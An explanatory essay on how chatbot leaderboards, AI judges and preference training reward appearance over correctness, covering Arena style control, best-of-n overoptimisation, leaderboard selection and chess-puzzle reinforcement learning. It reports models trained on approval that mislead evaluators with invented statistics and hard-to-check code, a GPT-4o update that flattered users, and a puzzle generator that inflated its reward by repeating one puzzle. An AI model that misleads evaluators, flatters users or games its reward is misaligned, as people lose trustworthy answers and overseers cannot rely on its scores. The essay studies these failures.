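Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. For text, visitors appear to see the style-controlled ranking first. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the style-controlled version from October 2026 as the default view on its *Chatbot Arena* page.

In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without the style adjustment the default for models that search the web, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. A style weight estimated from ordinary chat may be wrong for answers full of links and citations.

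Arena has since used the same method for biases unrelated to formatting. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting the votes. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

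Each term can correct only for a feature that Arena measures. The style data LMArena released in 2025 consist of token and formatting counts, which do not capture an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone made crowdworkers miss factual errors. A model that gained votes through such a tone could therefore keep most of that advantage after the adjustment.

### Whether adjusting for length removes real quality

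A long answer may win because it is better. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting for example that working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of careful reasoning to length, and a model that reasons carefully would score lower than it should.

Scale AI's ranking shows how this might happen. It adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, because users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of thoroughness. But some models are slow because they reason before they answer, and on harder prompts the Claude models that reasoned first beat the versions that didn't. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and the ordinary version from second to fourth. If the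 extra reasoning improved the answers, the adjustment lowered the reasoning version's rank partly for giving better answers.

Not adjusting for length also has a drawback, because a model then keeps every vote it wins by padding its answers. Publishing both rankings lets readers see how much the adjustment matters. A model that does well on both probably doesn't owe its position to length, while one that falls twelve places after the adjustment, as Grok-2 mini did, needs a closer look. The two rankings can't show whether its longer answers were padded or more complete. LMSYS hoped to find out through randomised trials, which can vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

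Someone choosing a chatbot will receive its answers at their usual length, so the unadjusted ranking is a better guide to whether other users liked them. The adjusted ranking is more useful for comparing what the models know or can do, although it still depends on what voters noticed.

### Testing rankings against answer keys

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether comparisons rank models correctly. Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) did this with five benchmarks and between 10 and 27 models on each. They ranked the models by accuracy, using the answer keys. They then removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers, and showed pairs of answers to an AI judge without the key. The judge chose the answer it considered more likely to be correct, and they used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a second ranking.

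The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The last column of the table gives the share of model pairs that its choices put in the wrong order. A random ranking would get about 50% of them wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions in many subjects | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 7.4% |
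| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 20% |

The study's main result, a Spearman correlation above 0.9 between the two rankings, holds for the first four benchmarks. SimpleQA was much harder for the judge, gpt-oss-20b, which got only 4.9% of the questions right when it answered them itself. It still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order by comparing answers.

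Remeli and Hardt also had each judge grade answers one at a time as correct or incorrect. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, this raised the share of SimpleQA model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20% to 38.2%. Results for the other judges, converted here from the correlations in the paper, were less consistent.

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong order when comparing answers | Wrong order when grading answers singly |
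|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38.2% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Comparing answers worked better than grading them for three of the four weak judges. However, Phi-4's comparisons ranked the models only slightly better than chance, and Gemma's were not much better than Phi-4's. A judge that knows few of the answers may rank models well, as gpt-oss-20b did, or badly, and nobody could tell which without an answer key. On the other four benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b did slightly better when it graded answers singly than when it compared them.

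The two methods also treated unanswered questions differently. Claude models declined to answer between 36% and 62% of the SimpleQA questions, and Remeli and Hardt removed those cases from the comparisons. When grading single answers, a judge had to recognise that a model had declined. Phi-4 marked 77% of these replies as incorrect, which lowered models that often declined in its ranking and helps explain its very poor result. The accuracy ranking counted only the questions each model attempted. The SimpleQA results therefore don't show whether comparisons reward a model for guessing when it should decline.

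### How appearance helped the judge

About 58% of the comparisons were tied pairs. This split is approximate, because Remeli and Hardt give the share of decisive pairs as 26% to 37%, depending on the benchmark, which doesn't quite fit. In a tied pair, a judge looking for the correct answer has to choose on some other basis. Even so, adjusting for LMSYS's four style features changed the ranking very little, as did adjusting for a judge's preference for models from its own company. The adjustments brought modest improvements on some benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro.

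The judge tended to choose the more accurate model's answer even when both answers were equally correct, so these tied comparisons still helped rank the models. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only the tied comparisons, 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with about 10% when they used all the comparisons.

Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo. After giving their final answer, some models keep repeating the last sentence, or write a new question and answer it. On BIG-Bench Hard, this happened in 65% of answers overall, but in none of GPT-4o's and 97.8% of those from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. Weaker models echoed more, so a judge who marked down repetition would tend to favour the more accurate model.

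To test whether echo itself affected the judge, Remeli and Hardt took pairs in which neither answer had this fault and added repeated text to one of them. o3 judged 500 pairs in each version of the test. It chose answer A 65% of the time when they changed neither answer, 29% when they added repetition to A, and 81% when they added it to B.

The effect was much smaller in decisive pairs, where moving the repeated text from one answer to the other changed the judge's choices by 7 percentage points, compared with 52 in the main test. This suggests that the judge relied on correctness when it could. But the result comes from only 108 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval includes effects of up to 21 points.

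Appearance therefore helped the judge because the less accurate models also wrote worse-looking answers. Although style control had a small effect, appearance could still have had a large influence, because echo is not one of the four controlled features and answer length only partly captures it. If a less accurate model wrote clean, confident and well-organised answers, the same reliance on appearance could rank it too high.

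Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons. Developers have a reason to do this on public leaderboards, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena. Remeli and Hardt also leave open whether their result extends to open-ended work. Their judges were told to look for the correct answer, whereas Arena's visitors can vote for whichever answer they prefer.

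The models' wide range of ability probably also improved the agreement. They ran from tiny models to Claude Opus 4, and Remeli and Hardt dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they restored some of these models for GSM8K, agreement fell only slightly. But their measure gives mistakes at the top and bottom of the ranking equal weight, while users and developers often care most about the top few models.

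### When tied pairs reverse the order

A simple calculation shows how tied pairs can put the wrong model first. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and their errors are independent. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Only A is right | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% |
| Only B is right | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% |
| Both are right | 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% |
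| Both are wrong | 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% |

The first two rows are the decisive pairs, which make up 46% of the total. The other 54% are tied. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 85% of decisive pairs. A then wins most of the pairs in which it alone is right, and a few in which B alone is right:

0.28 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.265

Let q be the share of tied pairs that B wins. A's overall win rate is then

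0.265 + 0.54(1 − q)

If the judge splits the tied pairs evenly, A wins 53.5% of all comparisons and correctly comes first. If B wins 60% of the tied pairs, A's win rate drops to 48.1%. The order reverses once B wins more than about 56.5% of the tied pairs, even though the judge is still right in 85% of the decisive pairs.

A better judge of correctness would not help much. Even if the judge decided every decisive pair correctly, B would take the lead by winning just over 59% of the tied pairs, because A has only a 10-point advantage in decisive pairs and more than half of all comparisons depend on something other than correctness.

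Reversing this ranking would not take a large bias. With the length weight that LMSYS estimated in 2024, one unit of the rescaled length difference would give B a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, which is almost enough. The comparison is rough because the weight is an average over all votes. Length would probably also affect some decisive pairs. When B's wrong answer was the longer one, this would lower the 85% figure and make a reversal easier.

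Real models often fail on the same hard questions, which makes their ranking easier to reverse. Suppose A can answer everything that B can, plus another 10% of the questions. Then 90% of pairs are tied, and B takes the lead if it wins about 54% of them. A larger difference in accuracy makes the ranking harder to reverse. If A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, again with independent errors, B would have to win about 68% of the tied pairs. A moderate preference for style is therefore much more likely to reverse the order of two close competitors than to put a poor model above an excellent one.

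Letting judges declare a tie can reduce the problem. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model, so if judges declared a tie whenever both answers were right or both were wrong, A would get its 53.5%. But judges who can't check the answers may never recognise a tie, and may choose the more polished answer instead.

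## What happens when models are selected or trained to win

The models in Remeli and Hardt's tests competed in whatever style they already had. A developer who wants a higher score can have a model write many answers and keep the one a judge rates highest, test several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish the most popular one, or train the model until its answers score well. All these methods favour anything that raises the score, including features unrelated to correctness.

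### Keeping the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer has a correctness C and a showiness Z, both measured in standard deviations from the model's average answer. The judge's score is

S = C + bZ

The weight b is how much showiness counts relative to correctness. The correlation r between C and Z is positive if the more correct answers tend to be showier and negative if they tend to be plainer. If the two traits jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the winner's expected correctness takes three steps to work out:

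1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b² + 2br).
2. On average, the highest of n scores lies m standard deviations above the mean. For 16 answers, m is about 1.77.
3. An answer that scores s above the mean has an expected correctness of s(1 + br) / (1 + b² + 2br). The top of this fraction contains the covariance of correctness and score, 1 + br, and the bottom is the variance of the score.

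The winner's score is m√(1 + b² + 2br) above the mean. Using that as s gives

expected correctness of the winner = m(1 + br) / √(1 + b² + 2br)

The same steps give an expected showiness of m(b + r) / √(1 + b² + 2br). For the best of 16 answers, the results are:

| Weight on showiness (b) | Correlation (r) | Winner's correctness | Winner's showiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
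| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +1.43 | +1.69 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +1.53 |

A judge who gives showiness and correctness equal weight raises both by 1.25 when the two are unrelated. The winning answer is much showier than average, but it is also more correct. The improvement in correctness is about 30% smaller than it would be if the judge considered only correctness.

In the last row, the winner is less correct than an answer picked at random. This happens only when 1 + br is negative, so br must be below −1. Since a correlation cannot be lower than −1, the judge has to give showiness more weight than correctness, and the showier answers have to be clearly less correct. The correlation must be below −0.5 when b = 2, and below about −0.33 when b = 3.

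The correlation depends on which answers the judge is choosing from. Across models of very different ability, it may well be positive, as it seems to have been in Remeli and Hardt's tests. Among answers from a single model, it could be negative. Under a fixed word limit, for example, each showy sentence leaves less room for the working. In Hosking's experiment, the researchers found more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones from the same models.

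### When more selection makes answers worse

The number of answers affects only m, which is 2.51 for 100 answers and 3.24 for 1,000. So if selection improves correctness at all, the formula predicts that more selection will improve it further. This prediction assumes a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. It can fail if showiness has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common.

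Suppose a judge scores correctness accurately, except that one answer in a thousand contains a trick, unrelated to correctness, that adds ten points to its score. If the highest-scoring of 16 answers is selected, the trick rarely appears, and the winner's correctness averages 1.74. With 100 answers, the average rises to 2.27. With 1,000 answers, the trick appears at least once in 63% of cases, and an answer containing it then always wins, so the average falls to about 1.37, compared with 3.24 without the trick.

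If the score boost from tricks has a true heavy tail, a larger search can always find a more extreme trick, and the gain in correctness can shrink towards zero. But tricks that are unrelated to correctness can't make the winner less correct than an average answer. The winner can be less correct than average only if answers with extreme scores also tend to be less correct.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then used a small model to pick the best of n answers from a version of GPT-3. As n grew, the chosen answer's score from the small model kept rising,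 while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n selection, a simple formula fitted the large reward model's score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement over the original model's average answer, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The square of d is the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and its training data. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it also worked at 60,000.

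Reinforcement learning led to a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and reduced the decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ too much from the reward model's training data, and they show with a calculation much like the one above that normally distributed errors can't explain it. For example, if the longer answers in the training data were always better, the reward model may learn that length is always good. Strong selection will then yield answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

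The experiment could not show whether the answers became less correct, because the large reward model was also only a judge. If both reward models gave higher scores to confident prose, selection would produce more of it and both scores would go up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

Later researchers found similar declines with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the model's answers rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so wordiness was probably not the only cause. Models with less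 capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices and derived a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. In their account, too much optimisation can make performance level off or decline, and how soon this happens depends partly on how many comparisons the developer has collected.

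### Testing many versions on a leaderboard

Developers can also apply best-of-n selection to whole models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google in Chatbot Arena battles from January to March 2025. Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release, so they could test many and publish only the best score.

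They had good reason to try. Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the leaderboard's scores were influencing billions of dollars of investment.

The more the versions' scores vary, the more a developer gains this way. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is about two standard deviations above the average, so the best version should score about 20 points above the average one if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 50 points above it if the standard deviation is 25.

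Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but their paper gives two incompatible results. One passage puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions and another at about 50 points for 20, although testing more versions should increase it. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores, which largely determines the result. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

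Luck accounts for part of any such gain. To measure it, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with two equally good models. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the luck, though the benefit fades as new votes come in after release.

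If voters really like one version of a model more than another, that difference remains when new votes are collected. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals for even these two scores overlap slightly, so luck may have contributed to the gap. LMArena argues that any sizeable lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But developers can't tell from votes whether that model is more accurate or just more appealing.

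After the criticism, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. These changes reduce the effects of luck and unequal access, but developers can still choose the version with the most appealing style.

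*The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one people can use. It cites Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta entered in an experimental version tuned for conversation.

Companies whose models compete on the site also receive many of its visitors' questions, which they can use for training. To measure how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They compared the copies with a version of Llama 3.1 on Arena-Hard, the 500-question benchmark with an AI judge, and also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key.

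| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena rightly pointed out that an AI judge decided these wins, so they do not show how much the model would have gained with human voters. The model may also have improved at the kinds of tasks Arena's users set, which MMLU does not test. Still, the win rate would have badly misled a reader who took it as a measure of general ability.

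### Training on human approval

Singh and colleagues had no measure of whether the winning answers were correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare correctness with human approval before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

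Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023, with 7 billion parameters, using three different rewards. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on earlier human verdicts on the same kind of arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

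Training barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but it raised human approval, the share of answers that evaluators accepted as correct, in all of them. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both the trained and untrained models got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False positive rate, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
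|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first reading experiment, the evaluators did worse than chance. Their error rate rose by nearly 16 points, while approval rose by only 6. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, they must have both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, so greater trust alone can't explain the rise in errors.

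The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Untrained models sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments stayed consistent. One response cited made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed with its argument because the figures seemed to support it.

Trained models also wrote less readable programs, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator tried. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the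 trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the results.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A checker can provide such a reward for some tasks, as in reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, but the experiment was meant to represent tasks where developers can rely only on people's opinions.

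### What happened when the model could read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and argued that the setup Wen and colleagues had presented as ordinary RLHF was far from ordinary. In both reading experiments, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check it.

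The model in training usually couldn't find the answer either, because the code cut its prompts to about 480 tokens, a small fraction of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and uncut versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model can still learn to argue well without seeing the relevant passage, though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

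Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

They also ran the newer model with the reasoning step, but with the cut stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text. When they reran the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. This undermines their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the fall, since changing the model or adding reasoning was enough to stop it.

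The original authors replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. People don't have time to check a long text for every answer, and withholding the story was meant to put the judge in a similar position. Judges in earlier research had also worked without the full story. On the cut prompts, the authors said that common training software shortens long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

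The argument about limited time has some merit, because real judges often can't check everything. But Wen's evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had nothing to search. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research had other help assessing arguments. They also note that the original paper did not mention either restriction, so readers could not account for them.

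Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments, and the repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have found those mistakes easier or harder to spot. Training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining mistakes more convincing. In the best-of-n calculation, correctness and showiness rise together under ordinary conditions.

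The programming experiment is harder to dismiss. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward was based on running the programs. Evaluators could run them too, yet they accepted many more wrong programs after the model was trained. Repeating the experiment with higher token limits would show how much of the effect was due to the original limits.

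The human results still show that a model can learn to convince motivated evaluators that wrong answers are correct when its reward doesn't track correctness well. The repaired run suggests that training on preferences can make a model more accurate when the model and its judge both have the information they need. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF resembles the original setup, partly because companies rarely publish the details.

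### Approval from users and the GPT-4o rollback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising a model for human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people. They say that this has already happened in commercial products, but through feedback from users rather than from the paid annotators used in standard RLHF. Annotators can follow instructions to check an answer, whereas users often ask because they don't know the answer, and may approve of advice before trying it.

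The best-known failure in a product was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Such agreement is a form of showiness, and Fein and colleagues found it hard to correct in reward models.

### Rewarding persuasion and checking the facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion directly and checked the facts afterwards, using conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. Another language model then used web searches to check the claims in the conversations. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

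In part of the study, the researchers used best-of-n selection. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a version of Llama 3.1 wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

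Training the same models only to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. The loss of accuracy therefore came with selecting replies for persuasiveness, not with training on persuasive material in general.

The number of claims a model made seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether they were false. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's opinions more, and replies chosen by the reward model contained more such claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The models seem to have become less accurate as they made more claims.

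The effect was larger when the researchers combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. Those conversations contained an average of 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about 1 to more than 6, while the number of accurate claims rose from about 5 to more than 15.

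The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew, changed opinions by 3.5 points more, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial learning from text. They couldn't see those changes, so the comparison can't show whether training on human approval caused the difference.

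## Chess: a task where an engine checks the answer

In chess, unlike most of the tasks described so far, a program can check the answer. A chess engine searches possible continuations of a game and scores the resulting positions, and the best engines play far better than any human. An engine can show that a move loses even when the move delights spectators.

### How an engine scores a move

Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that a player's position is about as good as being one pawn ahead. Lichess, a free chess site, has a formula that turns this score into a chance of winning. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, used it to grade language models' moves:

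winning chance (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A chess engine scores each move by how much it changes the player's chance of winning, so nothing a model writes about its moves affects the score. An advantage of one pawn gives a winning chance of about 59%, three pawns 75% and five pawns 86%. A move that lowers the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points counts as an inaccuracy, by 20 as a mistake and by 30 as a blunder. Against an opponent that moved at random, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, blundered on 4.2%.

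An engine's score also depends on how far ahead it searches. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) treats a shallow search as an approximation of a player's intuition and a deep search as a more accurate evaluation. The shallow score then stands for how good a move looks, and the deep score for how good it is.

### The same sacrifice, one move apart

A well-known opening trap shows why the difference matters. The game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 d6 4. Nc3 Bg4. Black's bishop on g4 now pins White's knight on f3, because the bishop can take White's queen if the knight moves.

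Suppose White moves the knight anyway and captures a pawn with 5. Nxe5. If Black takes the queen, White checkmates in two moves with 6. Bxf7+ Ke7 7. Nd5#. The idea is spectacular but unsound, because Black can take the knight instead with 5...Nxe5. Black's knight then protects the bishop on g4, so White can't safely capture the bishop and has lost a knight for a pawn.

Suppose White first attacks the bishop with 5. h3, and it retreats to h5, where it still pins the knight. The same capture, 6. Nxe5, is now a strong move. Taking the queen allows the same checkmate. If Black takes the knight instead, White's queen can capture the unprotected bishop. After 6...Nxe5 7. Qxh5 Nxc4 8. Qb5+, White regains the piece and comes out a pawn ahead.

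A simple search that looks one move ahead for each player and counts the pieces would reject both captures, since White appears to lose a queen for a pawn. A spectator who enjoys queen sacrifices might admire both. A deeper search shows that Black has a good reply to only one of them. Engines score a move against the opponent's best reply, so a trap that works only on careless opponents gets a low score. Human and AI judges who miss errors are more like those opponents.

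### Which moves players call brilliant

Players who annotate games mark a brilliant move with two exclamation marks. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 of these moves from popular annotated games on Lichess. For comparison, they took several thousand moves that users had marked as good or given some other non-negative annotation.

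They analysed every move with two engines. Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest engines, while Maia, which learned from human games, is much weaker. Each engine searched 10 positions, then 100, and so on up to 100,000. After 10 positions, the brilliant moves tended to look worse than the others. After longer searches, Leela rated them higher than the others, but Maia's ratings of them stayed much lower than Leela's.

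Zaidi and Guerzhoy then trained a neural network to recognise brilliant moves from the engines' scores and the shape of their searches. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model that used only Leela's estimates of the winning chances before and after the move reached 61%, so players weren't just marking the strongest moves. When they changed only one of Maia's estimates, setting it to a certain loss, the network's brilliance score rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small, but it suggests that players admire a good move more when a weaker player would dismiss it.

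The labels came from anonymous users, and experts may have different tastes. Zaidi and Guerzhoy don't say whether these users had consulted an engine before awarding exclamation marks. If many had, the labels would show what people admire once they know that a move works, but would be little evidence of whether they can tell without an engine. The comparison also left out moves that users had marked as bad, so it can't show how often people recognize that a flashy sacrifice loses.

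Chess.com, another playing site, explicitly requires a brilliant move to be sound. According to its help page *How are moves classified*, the move must be the best or nearly the best in the position, and it must be a good sacrifice of a piece. It must not leave the player in a bad position, and the player must not have been winning easily without it. In the opening trap, 6. Nxe5 could qualify but 5. Nxe5 could not. Zaidi and Guerzhoy object that the rule overlooks other kinds of brilliant moves and may give the label to some moves that don't deserve it. Those moves would still have to be the best or nearly the best in the position.

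### A reward for puzzles that are sound and surprising

Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, applied a similar condition to training. They trained a small model to invent chess puzzles, first on about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess and then with reinforcement learning. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, tested each position the model produced.

A puzzle of this kind is sound only if it has a single right answer, so one test required the winning chance after the best move to exceed the chance after the second-best move by at least 0.5. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. On that scale, a position narrowly passes if the best move puts the player three pawns ahead and the second-best leaves the game level. It fails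 if the two moves leave the player nine and five pawns ahead, because both win easily. A separate rule for positions with a forced checkmate rejects the puzzle if another line also leads to mate.

The other test was for counter-intuitiveness. To design it, Feng and colleagues chose 84 positions as good or bad examples and looked for engine statistics that ranked the good ones first. The best predictor was the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. Selkee and colleagues write the resulting score as

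c = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

Here d is that depth, up to a maximum of 50, and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. Captures lower the score because players consider them early. A position passes if c is above 0.1. It therefore passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find a move that captures nothing, or at least 13 to find one that captures a queen.

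A score that measures surprise well may still not capture what people enjoy. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score correlated with difficulty at 0.34 but with popularity at only 0.02.

During training, a position earned a reward of 1 if it passed both tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal. A surprising puzzle with two solutions therefore earned 0, the same as an unsurprising one. Reinforcement learning raised the share of positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess data. The share with a unique solution stayed at around 20%, so the improvement came almost entirely from positions becoming more surprising.

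In one of the published puzzles, White gives check with a rook and leaves both rooks undefended. Black takes one, and White quietly moves the queen to the corner, giving up the other rook too. The queen and a bishop then have an unstoppable attack. Stockfish takes a moment to find the idea but confirms that it is the only way to win.

### How the model inflated its reward

In early training runs, almost every position passed both tests after several hundred steps, but only because the model kept producing the same puzzle. The reward scored each position separately, so it did not penalize repetition. With further training, the model produced mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus for unpredictable output prevented the repetition, but the model then crowded the board with pieces and its average reward never rose above zero.

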